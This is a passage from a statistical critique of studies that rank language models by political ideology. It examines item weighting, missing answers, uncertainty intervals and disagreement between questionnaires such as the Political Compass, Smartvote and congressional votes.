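In this example, estimated weights start to beat equal weights at about 14 respondents. The calculation treats errors in the weights as unrelated to the answers. In practice, the same answers are used to estimate the weights and compute the scores, which makes estimated weights even less reliable. A hierarchical prior is a compromise between equal and estimated weights.

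Dhar and colleagues found evidence for simpler statistical models in their benchmark data. They used three models to choose the most informative half of the MMLU questions, then checked whether that half ranked new language models in the same order as the full set. The median correlation between the two rankings was 1.00 with equal discriminations, 0.83 with the two-parameter model and 0.69 with a model that also allowed for guessing. On the mathematics questions, all three gave correlations of at least 0.95. Discriminations were also the least consistent parameters across languages. These results concern ability and question selection, but they show that unequal weights can do harm even with about 100 respondents.

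Weighting items equally doesn't systematically reverse the models' order when they all answer the same correctly coded items. In the two-parameter model, the expected share of right-wing answers always rises as a language model's position moves to the right. Estimated distances between positions can still be biased, because the same change in position affects the share more in some parts of the scale than in others.

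Missing answers can also bias the order. Suppose two models both stand at zero, and β is 1.5 for every item. Half the items have a midpoint of −1, and each model gives the right-wing answer to these 82% of the time. The other half have a midpoint of 1, and each model gives the right-wing answer to these 18% of the time. If the first model answers everything, 50% of its answers are right-wing. If the second refuses every item with a midpoint of 1, 82% of its answers are right-wing, although both models have the same position. With accurate values of α, the two-parameter model would correct for this.

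*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) examines this problem in simulations with 8 to 12 systems. Simple averages became unreliable when answers were missing in a biased way and items differed greatly in difficulty. The simulated answers came from the two-parameter model, so the results show how much that model helps when its assumptions hold. A study with many refusals can avoid the problem by comparing each pair of models only on items that both answered.

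Equal weights also count items unrelated to ideology as much as any others. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of MMLU, 3,697 of the 14,042 questions had an estimated discrimination of zero. On questions about government and politics, models with similar average scores could have different estimated abilities, and many of the models in one distinct band came from the Mistral family. The choice between equal and unequal weights can therefore shift the estimates for a whole family of models.

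A questionnaire with fixed weights, such as the Political Compass, also leaves no weights to estimate, but the researcher has to trust the weights its designer chose.

### Choose a remedy for the question at hand

To find out whether language models stand to the left of the public, a researcher needs answers from people. The assumption behind human calibration is worth making when the questionnaire is balanced, few items fail the tests, and removing those items barely changes the models' positions. Otherwise, she can use the human weights to compare the models with one another, but she shouldn't report their distance from the public.

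Answer probabilities are worth collecting when every model provides them under the same prompt. They are most useful when the budget covers only one query per item, because repeated queries can otherwise provide much of the same information.

Fine-tuned models are better for testing a questionnaire than for calibrating it. If a liberal and a conservative version of the same model give the same answer to an item, the item may be a poor measure of ideology, or the fine-tuning may not have covered the item's subject. Personas can help find confusing wording, but their answers vary too little and depend too much on the prompt to be used to estimate item parameters.

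If she only wants to order the six models, and they answered nearly all the items, equal weights are a sensible starting point. She can then repeat the analysis with human weights. If the two analyses order C and D differently, she should report their order as unresolved, even if each gives a narrow interval for the gap.

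## Judge a published ranking of model ideology

A published ranking usually gives each language model a point on a line or a place in a list, with little to show which parts of the order the data support. A reader can ask the same five questions of any study:

- How many distinct models took part, and on how many items did they disagree?
- Do the intervals allow for repeated runs, the choice of items and errors in the item parameters, or for only one of these?
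- Did the researchers estimate the item weights, fix them in advance, or treat estimates as exact?
- Did they test differences between models, or only report positions?
- Which conclusions would survive if neighbouring models swapped places?

Aldahoul and colleagues produced the most ambitious rankings so far, scaling 43 models against legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on the Political Compass and two similar online tests, SapplyValues and 8Values. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared the Political Compass with political questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested models on the Swiss voting-advice questionnaire Smartvote and on real Swiss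 referenda. The table also includes the earlier sections' comparison of Political Compass results in English, Spanish and French.

| Study | Models | Items | Uncertainty shown | Item weights | Differences tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldahoul and colleagues, bills | 42 | 1,221 | None | Estimated with 1,327 legislators | None |
| Same study, court cases | 40 | 1,749 | 95% posterior intervals | Estimated with 16 justices | None |
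| Same study, survey | 41 | 46 | None | Estimated with 60,000 voters | None |
| Sakhawat and colleagues | 26 | 62, 46 and 70 | Spread over ten runs | Fixed by the tests' designers | All models at once; open against closed models |
| Faulborn and colleagues | 11 | 89 | Bootstrap intervals | Equal | One questionnaire against the other |
| Barmettler | 66, with 8 on referenda | 67 and 48 | Bootstrap intervals | Estimated from 184 members of parliament; equal for referenda | One instrument against the other |
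| Language comparison | 5 | 62 | Repeated runs and resampled items | Fixed by the test's designers | One language against another |

None of the tests in the last column compares one named model with its neighbour, although a ranking implies exactly that comparison.

The model counts can also mislead. Of the 43 models in the largest study, 22 come from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Faulborn and colleagues' 11 models belong to four families, and several are the original and chat versions of the same model. One of Sakhawat and colleagues' charts shows 33 models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick appear twice because each was in two experiments. The number of items that divided the language models is harder to find. Aldahoul and colleagues, for example, don't report it for the 1,221 bills.

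### How much people contribute to the scale

Aldahoul and colleagues used a different method for each comparison. They scaled the bills with W-NOMINATE in two dimensions and fitted a one-dimensional Bayesian item response model to the court cases. They analyzed the survey with principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that varies most between respondents. That sum accounted for 32% of the variation in the 46 answers.

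All three are forms of joint scaling, but people influence some of the scales much more than others. Legislators outnumber the models on a typical bill, so they largely determine its β and α. Voters dominate the survey even more. A court case, however, has at most nine justices and up to 40 language models, so the models can supply over 80% of the answers. For 305 of the 1,749 cases, no votes by individual justices were recorded, so the models' answers alone determined the item parameters.

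The court scale could therefore partly describe how language models differ, whether or not justices differ in the same way. The justices appear in a mostly familiar order, with Scalia, Thomas and Alito on the right and the Democratic appointees on the left, so the scale has kept some of its usual meaning. A stronger check would be to estimate the item parameters from the justices alone, drop the 305 cases, and see whether the models' positions change.

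The human data for the bills are better, but the chart shows only points, without intervals. The description of its second dimension is also hard to follow, because Aldahoul and colleagues describe the positive end as conservative on civil rights, then place most models "well above the Republican distribution" and call them liberal. Until someone clarifies the direction, readers shouldn't rely on the finding that models are liberal on that dimension.

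The survey chart has no intervals for individual models either, but another part of the study gives an idea of their width. The researchers fitted a two-parameter model to the same 46 questions and reported the inverse of each position's standard error. It was about 4.5 for strong partisans, which means a standard error of 0.22. If voters' positions have a standard deviation of one, as is usual for this kind of fit, two models near the strong partisans would have to be about 0.6 apart for a single comparison to separate them. (Aldahoul and colleagues use the inverse standard error to measure how inconsistent a respondent's opinions are. It is a better guide to precision, since it depends heavily on how close someone stands to the items' midpoints.)

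Many models can't be ranked on single issues because they have the same score. On healthcare, 32 of the 39 models in the issue table score exactly −0.21, where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican.

### GLM 5 Turbo changes sides

A model's rank can differ between two rankings because of estimation error, even if both measure the same position. It can also differ because the rankings measure different things, in which case narrower intervals will only make the disagreement clearer.

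GLM 5 Turbo, whose answers looked conservative on bills and liberal on the survey, is close to the centre on court cases. Ordinary estimation error is unlikely to explain its position on the bills. If a model responds to all 1,221 bills, β is only 1 for each, and p(1 − p) averages 0.15, the fixed-item standard error is 1/√183, or about 0.07. An error of that size might change the order of two neighbours, but it wouldn't move a model from one end of the group to the other.

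GLM 5 Turbo's survey position is much less secure. Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the survey with reworded prompts, and on average the model answered only 19% of the items usably under both the original and the reworded prompt. The figure was 4% when the prompt asked it to answer as a language model, and zero when the prompt dropped the role. Its scores on separate issues also vary widely, from −1.23 on government spending to 1.92 on immigration. Its place near the liberal end may depend a good deal on missing answers and how the researchers coded them.

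GLM 5 Turbo's move from the conservative end on bills to the centre on court cases is hard to explain because the role, the items, the answer options and the statistical method all changed between the two tests. To separate their effects, a researcher could give the model the same bills under several roles, then use one role with several kinds of item, and scale all the answers in the same way. If changing the role alone moves the model, the ranking describes models playing that role.

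The prompt checks are more reassuring for the 33 models that kept answering under every prompt. Agreement beyond chance between each model's answers to the original and reworded versions averaged 0.77. For a model that gives the conservative answer to about 20% of questions, that means three or four of its 46 answers changed. Changes that small hardly affect the finding that a model is on the left, but they could easily change the order of two models that differ on only a few questions.

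### A precise position for meaningless answers

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, is at the liberal end on both bills and court cases. In a check on bills from one Congress, its answers depended so heavily on the order of the options that agreement between orders was −0.10, slightly worse than chance. Agreement was also close to chance on survey questions. Its answers to court cases were stable, with agreement of 0.96, so option order can't explain its liberal placement on those.

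A scaling program assigns a position even to a respondent who ignores the questions. Suppose 100 items all have β = 1.5 and a midpoint of −1, and a respondent answers each by tossing a coin. They will agree with about half, which is what the two-parameter model predicts for someone at −1. The standard error is 1/√(100 × 2.25 × 0.25), or 0.13, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.26 to −0.74. This narrow interval reflects the items' midpoint, because the coin tosses contain no information about the respondent's ideology.

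A reader can check for this problem by looking at how well the fitted position predicts the model's answers. For the coin-tosser, it predicts no better than chance. Aldahoul and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B and three other models out of their issue tables because of refusals, instability or sensitivity to option order. The same standard would remove Llama 3.2 1B's position on bills from the main chart. A supplementary analysis of how often each model sides with each party on votes in the 118th Congress adds to the doubt, since it places Llama 3.2 among the most *Republican*-leaning models.

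### Repeated runs cannot settle the order

A reader who had the models' answers to individual items could run a sign test on every pair of models. Aldahoul and colleagues link to their data and code, and Sakhawat and colleagues and Faulborn and colleagues say theirs are available. Some published tables already allow weaker tests.

Sakhawat and colleagues, for example, give the mean and standard deviation of each model's Political Compass scores over ten runs. Dividing the standard deviation by √10 gives the standard error of the mean. The table shows four pairs of adjacent models in the economic ranking.

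| Neighbouring models | Economic scores | Gap | Standard error of the gap, repeated runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | −5.39 and −5.32 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.99 and −4.62 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B and GPT-5 Nano | −3.65 and −3.41 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Command R and Grok 4 | −1.42 and −0.44 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

The 26 models form 25 pairs of neighbours in the ranking. In separate t-tests with no correction for multiple testing, only six pairs differ at the 5% level, one of them barely. The models in each of the other 19 pairs could swap places in another set of runs, even with the same questions and prompt.

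Two models may differ very little even when repeated runs separate them perfectly. The economic scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not vary across ten runs, so the 0.37-point gap between them has a standard error of zero. But Debevc and colleagues estimate that moving from one extreme answer to the other on an economic item changes the score by 1.11 points on average. That move takes three steps, so a single step, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree", is worth about 0.37 points if the steps are equal. The whole gap could come from one model answering one item slightly more strongly.

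Faulborn and colleagues controlled for wording more carefully. They presented each of 89 statements in its original form, in a paraphrase and in a version with the opposite political meaning, so that a model that agrees with everything doesn't look ideological. They ran each version three times with each of ten introductions, which gave 90 answers per statement from each model. A classifier labelled the replies as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated, and the researchers dropped the third of the data where the classifier's confidence was lowest.

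The paper then computes intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples. Using that many samples makes the ends of the intervals numerically stable, but it doesn't add statements or models. The paper doesn't specify whether each resample kept the answers to one statement together. If the resamples drew answers separately, the intervals may be far too narrow. With about 60 remaining answers per statement and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the survey-sampling formula gives a variance factor of 1 + 59 × 0.2, or 12.8, so the intervals would need to be about 3.6 times as wide.

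### Overall tests and pairwise claims

Sakhawat and colleagues report that model identity explains 90% of the variance in economic scores over repeated runs. In a separate experiment with seven models and ten prompt wordings, it explained 97%, and the wording explained less than 1%. Because a few models at the ends can produce most of the variance, these figures show that the models aren't all alike, but not that each model differs from the next. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are six points apart on the economic axis, while half of the 26 models fall between −4.2 and −2.8.

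The same study compares open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. Closed models were more culturally progressive on SapplyValues, with a t statistic of 12.5 and a p-value below 10⁻²⁴. But each group had 110 observations, so the test evidently counted repeated runs as separate observations. If we average each model's runs and compare the 13 closed models with the 13 open ones, t falls to 2.7 and p rises to about 0.01, which is still evidence of a difference but much weaker. Seven of the closed models come from OpenAI and may not be independent, so even this p-value may be too low.

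In another test, Aldahoul and colleagues gave five newer models the opening questions from 883 political conversations that people had held with older GPT models. Three other language models judged whether each reply was liberal, conservative or neutral. The researchers conclude that all five lean further left than the older GPT models, and report that every difference is significant.

That conclusion doesn't hold for Grok 4.1 Fast. Its liberal replies outnumbered its conservative ones by 7.1 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for the originals. If the two sets of replies are treated as independent, the 95% interval for this 0.8-point difference runs from about −4 to 6 points. The reported test was significant because it compared all three categories, and Grok gave fewer neutral replies and more liberal and conservative ones. The test showed that Grok answers differently from the originals,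 but not that it leans further left.

Published totals are sometimes enough to show whether a test could separate two models. Barmettler reports how often eight models chose the side that won a Swiss referendum. GPT-5.4 did so in 47 of 48 votes and the runner-up in 46. They can differ on at most three votes, too few for a sign test to find a significant difference. Grok 4.20, in last place, matched the result in only 29. On the votes where exactly one of GPT-5.4 and Grok matched the result, GPT-5.4 must lead by either 18–0 or 19–1. Both splits give p-values below 0.0001, so the difference remains significant after correcting for all 28 pairs.

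However, matching the winning side doesn't measure a model's left-right position. The referenda took place between March 2021 and March 2026, so some models' training data may include the results. GPT-5.4's near-perfect score could reflect memorized results as well as moderate views.

### Different questionnaires give different orders

Faulborn and colleagues found that the Political Compass and the World Values Survey ranked their 11 models similarly but not identically. Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair in two rankings, was 0.6 on cultural questions and 0.71 on economic ones. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so if there were no ties, 11 pairs changed order on cultural questions and eight on economic ones.

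The choice of statements can affect whether a model is scored as left-wing or right-wing. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who refuse work shouldn't expect society's support. It also agreed with a World Values Survey statement that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. The first answer counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing, although both concern public assistance.

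Sakhawat and colleagues report stronger agreement between tests, with a correlation of 0.91 between the economic axes of the Political Compass and SapplyValues. The p-value is far too small for the 26 models in the main set, but it fits 70 observations, the number that seven models under ten prompts would give. The mean scores of the 26 models give a correlation of only 0.53, or 0.37 without Grok 4. For the Political Compass and 8Values, the reported correlation is 0.92, but the 26 means give 0.71.

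Some models rank very differently from one test to another. Command R is the second furthest right on the Political Compass but the tenth furthest left on SapplyValues. GPT-OSS 120B is 17th from the left on the Political Compass and second from the left on SapplyValues.

Run-to-run noise can't explain these changes. If two tests measure exactly the same thing, the expected correlation between their scores is roughly

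√(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2),

where reliability is the share of the variance between models' average scores that isn't noise. Over ten runs, both economic scores have a reliability of about 0.99, so noise would reduce a perfect correlation only to 0.99. Most of the shortfall must come from the choice of items or from differences in what the tests' designers mean by economic left and right.

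The social axis has a more basic problem. Among the 26 models, Political Compass scores for "authoritarian" versus "libertarian" had almost no correlation with SapplyValues' measure of authority (0.05), but a much stronger one with its measure of cultural progressivism (−0.64). A model can therefore rank as more libertarian than another because it gives more progressive answers about culture, regardless of its answers about state power.

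Language can also change the ranking. In the comparison of Political Compass results across languages, some shifts between Spanish and English were about as large as the gaps between models. Mistral Large's score shifted by 1.31 points between English and French, and a leftward shift of that size would move Mistral Medium past eight other models in Sakhawat and colleagues' economic ranking. On the Swiss referenda, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages 98% of the time, but Mistral did so 50% of the time.

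### From opinions to votes

The Swiss study contains the sharpest disagreement between two instruments. On Smartvote, the eight models agreed most with left-wing parties. The rank correlation between a party's left-to-right position and a model's agreement with it averaged −0.77. On the referenda, where models saw a short official summary and voted yes or no, this correlation averaged +0.34, and most models agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right.

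Barmettler's paired test gives p = 0.008, the smallest value possible with eight models, which occurs only when all eight move in the same direction. The general shift is therefore well supported, at least for these models, although eight related models are weaker evidence than eight independent ones. It isn't clear how much of the shift comes from replacing opinions with real proposals and how much from replacing four answer options with two.

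Grok also voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals, and Mistral on only eight. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so their scores on an ideological scale could reflect resistance to change rather than a political position.

A second conclusion is too strong for the data. Barmettler finds that a model's Smartvote position doesn't predict its direction on the referenda (correlation −0.25, p = 0.55) and describes the two as "decoupled". With eight models, a rough 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.8 to 0.55, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, moderately positive or absent.

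The eight models may also be too close together on Smartvote for their order to predict anything. Suppose their true positions have a standard deviation of 0.3 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3. Each instrument has a reliability of 0.5, so even if both measure the same thing, the expected correlation between their results is only 0.5. A weak correlation between two rankings is good evidence that they measure different things only if the models' true positions differ by much more than the error in the estimates.

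Combining several rankings can reduce the influence of any single test. David Rozado has ranked models this way. According to Barmettler's review, his work found leftward positions across 24 models, 15 orientation tests and four ways of measuring. A combined score still needs an interval that reflects disagreement between the measures. If a model's standardised scores on four measures have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard error of 0.5. Two such models need averages about 1.4 apart for a single comparison to distinguish them. The average can also hide the disagreement. A model that is 1.5 units to the right on bills, at zero on court cases and 1.5 to the left on a survey would average zero and appear moderate.

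### What survives

Broad comparisons between models and people are much more reliable than the order of the models. In Aldahoul and colleagues' survey analysis, all 41 models fall on the Democratic side of the scale, and even the most conservative are to the left of the average woman in the survey. Placing every model to the left of that average requires 41 comparisons with a figure estimated very precisely from thousands of voters, while a complete ranking of the models requires 820 comparisons between uncertain positions. On the court cases, every model shown is also to the left of Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kennedy.

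Barmettler's Smartvote results show why such claims can hold even when a ranking doesn't. On the main left-right dimension, the average of the 66 models was 3.64 between-model standard deviations from the average member of parliament. The models were close together and far from the centre of parliament. In a separate comparison, agreement was 92.3% among 19 leading models from different families and 88.6% among politicians from the same party. Swapping a few models' places in the ranking would hardly affect either result.

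These comparisons still assume that the items work similarly in people and models, and the results depend on the benchmark. The models look like strong Democrats when compared with voters, but mostly fall between the parties when compared with members of Congress. "Left of the average voter on these survey questions" is therefore a safer claim than "left-wing". The Political Compass has no human benchmark. Sakhawat and colleagues place 25 of their 26 models in its "libertarian left" quadrant, but that placement depends on where the test's designers chose to make the quadrants meet.

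Several studies also found that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, moves models to the left. Faulborn and colleagues found this in all three open families they tested. Aldahoul and colleagues found it for Falcon, Llama and Qwen on two surveys, with shifts of 1.0 to 3.4 points on a scale where strong Democrats and strong Republicans are about seven points apart. The two Llama models that Sakhawat and colleagues compared moved left on the Political Compass's economic axis, one by 3.75 points and the other by only 0.37. These comparisons cover few families, and the estimates for base models are less certain because many of their replies are unusable. Still, the studies' agreement on direction is more convincing than any single ranking.

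The charge that rankings overstate differences is fair for ordered lists and for claims about which model is the most liberal or conservative, but less fair for the studies' main conclusions, which often concern the models as a group. Faulborn and colleagues' claim that no model is clearly on the right, for example, doesn't depend on how the 11 models are ordered. Some large differences between individual models also look real. Grok 4 is at the right-hand end of the economic scale on all three of Sakhawat and colleagues' tests, well separated from the models at the other end.

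Exaggerated differences can mislead researchers who use a ranking to choose models. Aldahoul and colleagues picked some of the most conservative and most liberal models on each issue, then had 1,523 people discuss policies with them. When the researchers told the models to argue for a side, people's stated views moved towards it. Without that instruction, the researchers detected no difference between the effects of the conservative and liberal models (odds ratio 0.98, 95% interval 0.82 to 1.17).

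Ordinary conversations with a model may not persuade people. But chance tends to exaggerate the extremes of a ranking, so the two groups of models may have been closer than they seemed. Retesting the chosen models on new questions before the experiment would have shown how much of the gap was real.
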